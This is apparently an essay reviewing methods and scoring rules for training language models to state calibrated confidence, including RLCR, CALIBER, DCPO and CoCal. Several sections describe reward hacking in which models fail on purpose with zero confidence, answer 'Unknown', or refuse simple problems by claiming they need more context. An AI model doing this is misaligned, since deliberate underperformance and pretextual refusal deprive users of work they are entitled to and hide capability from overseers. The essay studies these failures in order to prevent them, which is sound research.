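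A language model is perhaps most like the expert in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, who recommends an action to a client and predicts what will happen if the client takes it. The client follows the advice and pays according to the prediction and the result. A suitable payment rule can make it worthwhile for the expert to name the best action and state its expected value honestly, but, apart from some special cases, it can't also elicit the rest of the forecast. This limit doesn't matter for answers that are simply right or wrong, because the expected value is $p$, which is the whole forecast. It would matter for essays with several possible grades, because very different forecasts can have the same expected grade.

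A forecast can also change the outcome, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper rules don't deter experts from using this influence, and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter them. A language model that states its confidence before answering can similarly write "0" and then fail on purpose.

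### RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained language models with the combined reward at $w=1$ and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z-(q-z)^2.$$

The theorem has two parts. First, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the answer's chance of being right. Second, when confidence is set this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

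Training started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and used GRPO with 32 sampled responses per question. The model reasoned, gave its answer, analyzed what might be wrong with that answer, and then stated its confidence. A further reward encouraged this format.

One training set came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 questions and both from another third, so that the training set would include many questions the model couldn't answer reliably. They tested the model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets. For comparison, they trained another model on correctness alone, then trained a separate seven-billion-parameter classifier to judge that model's answers.

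| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points compared with the correctness reward. Accuracy was also lower by 0.4 points with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, 0.9 with Qwen3-8B and 0.2 with Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics. A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way, so none of these differences is strong evidence alone. But accuracy was lower in all four comparisons, so RLCR may reduce it slightly.

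The calibration result varied more between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. Its confidence was also far from reliable on other datasets. When the Qwen2.5 model gave different answers to the same question across attempts, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

A model can also look well calibrated on average when its stated confidence is poor. The model trained on correctness alone almost always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. This looked like good calibration on a common-sense test where the model was right about 90% of the time, but it would have stated much the same confidence on a test where it usually failed.

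Training on the confidence reward improved calibration more than having the model write an analysis before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so it kept most of the benefit while its average response shortened from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the model needed training on the confidence reward to become well calibrated.

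On mathematics, RLCR was as well calibrated as the separate classifier but worse at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. Its analyses were generic, so Damani and colleagues tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 solutions with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This raised AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on subjects other than mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting rather than lost knowledge.

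After training, the model's confidence can also help choose the answer. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote or taking the most confident response.

### The same reward under another name

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, also trained a model to state its confidence after answering. The reward is $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence. This is the same as RLCR's reward, since $1-(1-p)^2=2p-p^2$.

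On factual questions, accuracy rose from 0.345 to 0.358 after training, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of errors given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The combined reward can therefore correct severe overconfidence without making the answers less accurate than before training. These figures don't show whether the confidence penalty itself helped or hurt accuracy, because that would require a comparison with a model trained on correctness alone.

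Guo, Gu and colleagues also compared the trained model with the original. The output probabilities differed most at the position where the model writes its confidence, and the internal representations stayed similar. They conclude that the model already had some information about its own reliability and learned to express it. This is consistent with accuracy barely changing, but reinforcement learning with a different reward or a longer run could change the answers much more.

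In a second experiment, the model was trained to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the expected reward is $7p-2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below about 0.57. This reward is also safe in the earlier sense, because a right answer earns more than a wrong one whether or not the model uses the marker.

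Average accuracy on six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Much of the accuracy gain may have come from better formatting, because the original model ended only 58.9% of its responses with a proper answer line, while the trained model almost always did.

### Training on confidence alone

Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness on HotpotQA and continued training it on the Brier penalty alone, with no correctness reward. Accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its Brier score and ECE perfect. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they left the answer out of the loss and trained only the analysis and the confidence number.

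In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw the same kind of failure in a model that states its confidence before it answers. They trained the model on correctness for one pass through the data, then on confidence alone for a second pass. The confidence target was the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that were right, so the model could get a perfect score in the second pass by always answering wrong and predicting that it would. During that pass, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter.

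One problem was to find the value of $x$ that makes the vectors $(2,1)$ and $(x,-1)$ parallel. The answer is −2, but the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. It also refused a simple trigonometry problem, saying the instruction was unclear. A person reading only these replies might mistake them for caution, and ECE would not reveal the failure either, because the low confidence was accurate.

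Always being right would earn the same perfect score, but that is harder to achieve than failing, which a model can do on any question. Once some low-confidence refusals appear among the sampled responses, training can make them more common, and low confidence then becomes accurate for more questions.

### Comparing safe and unsafe rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied a wider family of rewards. A right answer with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$, so the extra reward for being right can vary with confidence. They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three requirements:

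- Higher confidence earns more on a right answer and less on a wrong one.
- Honest confidence gives the highest expected reward.
- With honest confidence, an answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected reward.

Their theorem gives a test for the weak form of these requirements, which allows ties:

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for every } c, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0).$$

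The equality makes honest confidence optimal, and the inequality beside it makes $f$ rise and $g$ fall as confidence increases. Under the last condition, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. Because $f$ rises and $g$ falls, the same is true at every higher confidence. The Brier penalty with weight $w$ has $f(0)=1-w$ and $g(0)=0$, so the limit is again $w=1$.

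A quiz helps explain these rewards. A right answer scores 1, a skipped question scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Someone with a 0.6 chance of being right should therefore answer if $t$ is 0.5, when an error loses 1 point, but skip if $t$ is 0.8, when it loses 4. Suppose a model faces many such quizzes with different values of $t$ and answers in those where $t$ is below its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that weighted averages of these quiz scores give non-hackable rewards. Giving each quiz the weight $2(1-t)$ produces exactly RLCR's reward. An honest model never gains by giving a worse answer, because no quiz gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one.

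This wider family even includes a reward with a logarithmic penalty, the Brier-log hybrid, which gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its penalty for a confident error has no limit, but at a confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both score 0. The ordinary logarithmic score is unsafe because it penalizes right answers at low confidence without limit, and the hybrid has no such penalty.

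Tan and colleagues tested the rewards mainly on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters. They trained it separately on two mathematics datasets, on HotpotQA, and on a version of HotpotQA with two randomly chosen paragraphs removed from each question. The table shows accuracy after training, using the hardest group of questions in the first three columns. If the chance of being right is below the value in the second column, a deliberate error would earn more than an honest attempt.

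| Reward | Failing pays below | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and Brier, w = 1 | Never | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, w = 2 | 0.5 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithm, w = 1 | 0.65 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and logarithm, w = 0.19 | 0.013 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
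| Brier-log hybrid | Never | 31.7% | 29.2% | 19.2% | 64.4% |
| Brier or logarithm only | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The unsafe rewards sometimes destroyed accuracy. In other cases they lowered it at every level of difficulty, with the largest relative drop on the hardest questions. On the modified HotpotQA, the Brier penalty with $w=2$ lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. One would expect this pattern if the model attempts questions it can probably answer and gives up on the rest. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

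The logarithmic score with a weight of 0.19 did no visible harm, although it is unsafe in theory. The expected reward falls as $p$ rises only when $p$ is below about 0.005, so this would rarely matter in practice. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, which removes the remaining incentive to fail.

### The optimum and the trained model

The theorems describe the best possible response to a reward, which training may never reach. In the table, the Brier penalty with $w=2$ hardly changed accuracy on the hard BigMath questions. The model was right on only about a third of them, so on many a deliberately wrong answer would have received a higher reward. The model either did not find this strategy or did not adopt it during the run. Training can reinforce only responses the model produces, so a model that rarely gives wrong answers on purpose has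 few chances to learn that doing so can raise its reward.

Damani and colleagues observed both outcomes with the logarithmic score. In one task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, an invalid option, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic reward with $w=1$, it did this almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero, while a model trained with RLCR reached 34.4%. On HotpotQA, accuracy did not collapse under the logarithmic reward: it was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. The first task encouraged deliberately wrong answers because even the best guess was usually unlikely to be right, and the prompt gave the model an answer that was certain to be wrong.

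Good results with an unsafe reward are therefore weak evidence that the reward will remain harmless. The model could still learn to exploit the reward's bad incentive if training ran longer, the questions were harder, or the model refused more often at the start.

Accuracy can fall in training even when no deliberate error can earn more than an honest attempt. The Brier-log hybrid meets this condition, but it lowered accuracy on the hard DeepMath questions from 41.9% to 29.2%, and on the easy ones from 53.1% to 33.1%. One possible cause is that the hybrid gives little incentive to improve on difficult questions. If confidence is honest and the chance of a correct answer is $p$, the slope of the hybrid's expected reward is $-\ln(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$ this is about 0.11, compared with 0.2 for RLCR and 1 for correctness alone. The hybrid's unlimited penalty for confident errors could also make training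 less stable.

Rewards with the same optimum can also leave different errors in the stated confidence. If an answer's true chance of being correct is 0.6, stating either 0.4 or 0.8 raises RLCR's expected penalty by 0.04 compared with stating 0.6. Tan and colleagues designed other non-hackable rewards that penalise errors in one direction more than the other. In most of their experiments, models trained with a heavier penalty on overconfidence were less overconfident, even though honest confidence was optimal under every reward. A designer could use such a reward when one kind of error does more harm, but these results are also a reason to measure calibration after training instead of inferring it from the theorem.

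### CALIBER

Before working on a problem, a model can estimate how often it solves problems like this one, and afterwards it can judge the solution it has written. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence at both points. The target for the first confidence is the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are right. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight sampled answers are right, the first confidence should be 0.75 in all eight responses, while the second should be high in the six right ones and low in the two wrong ones. The rewards for correctness, format and each of the two confidence estimates have equal weight.

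Combining all the rewards from the start worked badly for Finlay and colleagues. GRPO compares responses to the same question, and these all have the same target for the first confidence. If the model states nearly the same first confidence each time, the rewards for it hardly differ and provide little training signal. The first estimates soon collapsed to a handful of values. They therefore began with a warm-up stage that rewarded only the first confidence and the format. This stage lasted 400 of the 500 training steps for a model with seven billion parameters and 100 steps for one with 30 billion.

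The warm-up resembles the confidence-only training that led Li and colleagues' model to refuse simple problems. Accuracy did not collapse here, perhaps because the warm-up was short enough or because correctness training followed it. The published accuracies were measured after the second stage, which could have reversed an earlier loss.

The table gives results on held-out mathematics problems. It includes a version of the method that trains only the first confidence and another that swaps the two targets. For models with two estimates, AUROC and ECE refer to the second.

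| Training | 7B accuracy | AUROC | ECE | 30B accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.9% | 0.502 | 0.211 | 83.3% | 0.528 | 0.162 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.753 | 0.092 | 82.6% | 0.807 | 0.029 |
| Confidence before answering | 80.1% | 0.681 | 0.070 | 82.8% | 0.508 | 0.023 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.806 | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.797 | 0.022 |
| CALIBER, targets swapped | 79.3% | 0.790 | 0.024 | 82.3% | 0.739 | 0.087 |

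CALIBER clearly improved on RLCR for the smaller model. For the larger one, RLCR was already well calibrated and ranked answers slightly better than CALIBER did. The version of the larger model that stated its confidence only before answering had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was close to chance. It probably gave nearly the same confidence every time, like estimator A in the first table of imaginary scores.

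These experiments are also a new test of RLCR, which was retested in work on two methods that separate the rewards as well. On mathematics problems, the training subject, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point at both model sizes. But the larger RLCR model lost much more accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and a test on mathematics alone would have missed this. It was right only 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the model trained on correctness alone and 58.0% for CALIBER. The smaller RLCR model showed no such loss, and the cause is unclear.

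CALIBER's calibration advantage was larger on some unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, a collection of obscure factual questions, the smaller models were right only about 5% of the time. CALIBER was still far too confident there, with an ECE of 0.296, but RLCR (0.546) and the version with swapped targets (0.529) were worse.

Finlay and colleagues attribute the gains on unfamiliar questions to matching each confidence estimate with the right target. The swapped version's higher ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets, at both sizes, supports this. However, its warm-up also differed: it rewarded correct answers and trained the second confidence first. Giving both versions the same warm-up rewards, apart from the targets, would show more clearly how much the matching matters.

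## Keeping answer and confidence apart in language-model training

A reward can have the right optimum and still train a model badly. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, on questions that each came with a threshold $t$. They used the quiz scoring described earlier, in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ and the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The trained model refused at much the same rate at every threshold. It refused questions even at $t=0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and its accuracy there was often lower than that of a model trained on correctness alone.

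RLCR's combined reward also has the right optimum, but GRPO's arithmetic could still distort what the model learns from it. GRPO computes each response's advantage by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all responses to the same question, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes every token in the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

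Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times and states confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. If only correctness counts, all four advantages are zero and the question has no effect. RLCR's rewards are 0.99 for the first three responses and 0.96 for the fourth. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this tiny difference into advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. Training then makes the whole fourth response less likely, including its correct reasoning. (Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, and the fourth advantage is then only about −0.02.)

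Much of this is noise that should average out over many questions, unless one style of reasoning, such as listing possible objections, tended to end in a lower stated confidence.

### The gradient-conflict proposition

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that there is a more basic problem. They state a proposition that, for an overconfident model, the direction that raises accuracy opposes the direction that reduces calibration error. It concerns a single question. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$, let $R(y)$ be 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to it. There are three premises:

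- The model's confidence is an average over the responses it might give, $C=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\phi(y)$. Its accuracy is the corresponding average of correctness, $A=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$.
- Confidence is positively correlated with correctness, so right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.
- The model is overconfident, which means that $C$ is greater than $A$.

The calibration loss $\ell(C,A)$ rises as $C$ moves further above $A$, so training should lower $C$. Since $C$ is an average, the model can lower it by giving high-confidence responses less often. But those are more often the right ones, so accuracy falls too. Ma and colleagues express this as an inner product, which is negative when two directions oppose each other. For the directions that improve accuracy and calibration, they find that it equals

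$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi),$$

where Cov is the covariance. Both factors are positive under the premises, so the product is negative. The inner product measures steps by their effect on the response probabilities, and the formula is exact if the model can adjust each probability independently. A real network can do this only approximately, because its responses share parameters.

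The overconfidence premise is realistic. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correctness alone, its average confidence on a set of competition problems, measured by the probability of the whole response, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

For example, suppose a model chooses equally often between a right answer with confidence 0.9 and a wrong answer with confidence 0.7. Its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.8. If $a$ is the probability of choosing the right answer, the average confidence is $C=0.7+0.2a$. With the two confidences fixed, the only way to lower $C$ is to choose the right answer less often. At $a=0.4$, $C$ falls to 0.78.

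### Letting accuracy move

The accuracy in this example is also $a$, so it changes at the same time. Ma and colleagues use the model's current accuracy as the target of the calibration loss, but their proof differentiates the loss only with respect to confidence and so treats accuracy as a constant.

| Chance of the right answer | Average confidence | Gap if accuracy stays at 0.5 | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
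| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0 |

Choosing the right answer less often makes calibration worse, because accuracy falls faster than confidence. With accuracy held at 0.5, however, it appears to improve calibration. When accuracy can change, the calibration loss favours the right answer and the conflict disappears.

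This is not peculiar to the numbers. Suppose the loss depends only on the gap $C-A$, and let $d$ be the difference between the average confidence of right responses and that of wrong ones. The covariance is then $A(1-A)\,d$. Including the missing term changes the inner product to

$$\ell'\,A(1-A)(1-d),$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so $d$ can equal 1 only if every right response has confidence 1 and every wrong one has confidence 0, and such a model is not overconfident. For an overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the inner product is therefore positive.

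The proposition does hold if a stop-gradient detaches the accuracy target. In the earlier example, where a head predicted a loss, detaching the target prevented the predictor from getting worse to match the estimate. Here it also removes the incentive for the predictor to get better.

RLCR compares each stated confidence with the correctness of that response, not with an average, so the proposition doesn't describe its reward. In the two-answer example, the right answer receives a reward of 0.99 and the wrong one −0.49. The difference is 1.48, compared with 1 for correctness alone, so the confidence penalty increases the incentive to give the right answer.

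The argument is weaker still when the model states its confidence in tokens separate from its answer. After choosing an answer, the model can write 0.6 instead of 0.9, and 0.4 instead of 0.7, which lowers its average confidence from 0.8 to 0.5 without changing its answers. The formula still applies if each combination of answer and number is treated as a different response and accuracy is held fixed. But the conflict then comes from using the calibration signal to train the answer tokens as well as the number. The argument fits better where confidence is the probability of the answer itself, since the model can't change its confidence without also changing how likely it is to give that answer.

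So the proposition does not prove that calibration must reduce accuracy. Training might still lower accuracy in practice, through noisy advantages or through the layers that answer and confidence share, as happened in image networks. Several methods separate the answer from the confidence to different degrees.

### Masking wrong answers in Self-REF

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Its method, Self-REF, has the model answer the training questions, then adds a new token after each answer, "confident" if the answer was right and "unconfident" if it was wrong. The model learns to produce these tokens itself. Its confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both.

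Ordinary fine-tuning on this data would also train the model to repeat its own mistakes. If it had named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the training example would contain "Sydney" followed by the "unconfident" marker, and fine-tuning would make both more likely. Self-REF masks the gradient from the wrong answer, so the model still receives "Sydney" as input but learns only to produce the marker after it. Self-REF doesn't mask correct answers, so the model continues to learn the task from them.

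Chuang and colleagues used the scores for routing, sending low-confidence questions to a larger model. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model matched the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter one while passing on 39% of the questions. Routing by an ordinary fine-tuned model's answer probabilities required passing on 90%. On school mathematics, the figures were 65% and 70%. The larger model was easier to match because it had not been fine-tuned on these tasks.

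Masking improved routing accuracy for both small models in a test on science questions. But it blocks only the most direct form of damage, because the loss on the markers still changes weights that the model uses to answer.

### Separate advantages in DCPO

Ma and colleagues' DCPO makes a similar separation in reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a delimiter, then its confidence as a number. The answer and the confidence receive separate rewards, which GRPO normalizes separately. The correctness advantage applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence advantage applies only to the confidence tokens. In the example of four correct responses, the answer tokens would have an advantage of zero, and the advantage of −1.73 would affect only the stated confidence of 0.8.

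The target for the confidence number is the average of the share of the model's responses to the question that are right and the score of the particular response, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for those six and 0.375 for the other two. The share is less noisy than a single 0 or 1, and including the individual score trains the model to distinguish between its responses to the same question.

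The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the number and this target. Ma and colleagues prove that honest confidence is optimal under a strictly proper scoring rule, but absolute error is not one. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on a question and can't tell which responses are right. The targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 0.8 minimizes the expected absolute error, because more than half the targets have that value. Stating 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy, would minimize the expected squared error.

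In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps and tested it on five problem sets. One of these, MATH-500, has 500 problems of varying difficulty. The other four come from two American mathematics competitions, the AMC (2023 and 2024) and the harder AIME (2024 and 2025). The table gives unweighted averages over the five sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
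|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence from response probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target from the share of right responses only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target from the individual response only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. This is better evidence for separate advantages than the proposition, because it compares two versions of the same method. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-14B. Its average over the five sets was 64.3% for correctness alone, 64.5% for DCPO and 59.8% for RLCR.

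The separation may be incomplete. In one row, using only the individual response as the target lowered accuracy by about two points, although this target affects only the reward for the confidence tokens. The difference may be due to chance, but the same network produces both the confidence tokens and the answer tokens, so a training step on one can still change the other.

### The critic's value as confidence

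Another way to separate the answer from the confidence is to leave the confidence out of the text. PPO, the reinforcement learning method discussed earlier for game play, trains a critic that estimates the expected reward alongside the policy (the model that produces the answers). If the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's best estimate is the probability that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues used the critic's estimate at the last token of a response as the confidence score.

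They compared this with stated confidence on two tests. BeyondAIME has 100 very hard mathematics problems, and SimpleQA has factual questions, which are unlike the mathematics they trained on. The ECE figures use a smoothed version of the measure that doesn't sort answers into groups.

| Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.561 | 0.821 |
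| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | – | – |
| Correctness reward, critic's value | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| RLCR's reward, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.704 | 0.459 |

The critic had by far the best calibration on mathematics, and the model did not have to state its confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic was much worse calibrated than the model trained with RLCR's reward, although it ranked answers slightly better. The models answered only about 3% and 6% of these questions correctly, so the confidence estimates from a critic trained on mathematics were far too high.

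The value is also a poor guide to individual steps of an argument. Wu and colleagues observed that the value dropped when the model noticed a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused the contradiction. This makes sense because the critic estimates whether the final answer will be right, and an unnoticed mistake may not change that estimate.

In PPO, the critic affects the policy through the advantages, even when it has its own network. This happens whether or not anyone later uses the critic's values as confidence scores, so using them that way does not interfere further with the policy.

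### A companion network in CoCal

CoCal, introduced in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026), goes further by training a confidence network that plays no part in training the policy. The network learns from answers that reinforcement learning already produces. At each training step, the policy writes eight responses to each of 256 questions, and a program marks them right or wrong. Over 120 steps, this gives 245,760 marked responses.

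For each response, CoCal takes the policy's last-layer activations at the final token and their average over all the response's tokens. A small network with four hidden layers turns these into a score between 0 and 1. In practice, Ni and colleagues stored the activations and trained the small network afterwards, in the order the policy had produced the responses. They trained the policy with GRPO on correctness alone. The small network's gradient never reaches the policy, so the policy's answers are exactly those it would have given without CoCal.

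They tried two targets, both with squared error. The binary target is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, so the best estimate is the probability that the response is right. The group target replaces the 1 with the share of the question's eight responses that were right. If that share is 0.75, right responses get 0.75 and wrong ones get 0, so a network that can't tell them apart does best by estimating $0.75\times0.75=0.56$. This target therefore encourages underconfidence. In the mathematics tests, the policy's accuracy was 0.638, and average confidence was 0.644 with the binary target and 0.593 with the group target.

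The comparison used Qwen3-8B and the same five mathematics sets as Ma and colleagues, with each set weighted equally. PostCal is the same small network trained in the usual post-hoc way, on new responses from the finished policy.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| Correctness only, agreement among ten answers | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |
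| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| PostCal, binary | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal, binary | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |

RLCR ends 9.9 points below CoCal in accuracy, and DCPO ends 5.0 points below. CoCal's advantage over RLCR in calibration is much smaller and depends on when training stops. After 80 steps, RLCR has the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, at 0.097.

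Neither CoCal nor PostCal changes the policy, but CoCal's training data include responses from early in training, when the policy made more mistakes. A shortage of errors was the main weakness of post-hoc training for image classifiers, and collecting errors as the model improves is one way to address this. Ni and colleagues think these early errors may reduce overconfidence, but they note that the two sets of training data also differ in other ways. When they varied the amount of data, CoCal had both better calibration and better ranking than PostCal in seven of eight comparisons.

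CoCal's advantage was larger on factual questions, although it was trained only on mathematics. The group version had an average ECE of 0.104 over five sets of these questions, compared with 0.176 for the corresponding PostCal network, 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. Asking the policy for ten answers and measuring their agreement gave slightly better ranking than CoCal but an ECE of 0.322.

A companion trained at one stage also worked on the policy from another stage, with an AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. But averages like these can be high even when the companion fails on questions whose answers have changed, and Wang and colleagues found that old estimators did badly on such questions.

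### Why the accuracy figures disagree

The accuracy gaps in CoCal's comparison are much larger than those in the papers that introduced RLCR and DCPO. The table compares each method with training on correctness alone.

| Experiments by | Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR's reward | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
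| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 39.5% | – |

Differences in the starting model may partly explain RLCR's results. Damani and colleagues trained mainly from a model that had received only pretraining, while Qwen3-8B had already learned to follow instructions and reason. But when they also tried Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. Damani and colleagues also sampled 32 responses per question, while the other two studies of RLCR with GRPO sampled eight. Sampling more responses makes the average and standard deviation in GRPO less noisy.

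Differences in the model can't explain DCPO's results, since Ma and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both used Qwen3-8B, the same collection of training problems and the same number of steps. The stopping point seems to matter, however. In the runs by Ni and colleagues, DCPO's average accuracy was 62.2% after 80 steps and 58.8% after 120. RLCR's rose from 53.9% at step 40 to 56.1% at step 80, then fell back to 53.9% at step 120. Both methods would have looked better if they had been compared at step 80 instead of step 120.

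Some of the gap comes from asking for a confidence number at all. The model that Ni and colleagues trained on correctness alone scored 63.8% normally but 60.2% when the prompt also asked it to state its confidence. Ma and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 60.4% to 57.4%. Against the 60.2% baseline, DCPO's deficit is 1.4 points instead of 5.0, and RLCR's is 6.3 instead of 9.9. This comparison may understate their deficits, because those two methods used the confidence format during training. But a user who wants the model to state its confidence gets the lower score even without any confidence training.

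The test sets are also small, apart from MATH-500.

| Test set | Problems | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 86.0% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 47.3% | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 34.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 85.8% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 45 | 65.1% | 59.6% | 58.9% |

There is almost no gap on MATH-500, and AMC 2023 alone accounts for nearly half of RLCR's gap. If every problem counted equally, RLCR would be about 3.1 points behind and DCPO about 1.3. Ni and colleagues sampled ten responses to each competition problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the effect of having only 30 or 40 problems. Their five random seeds varied only the companion network, so the accuracy figures don't show how much accuracy would change if each policy were trained again.

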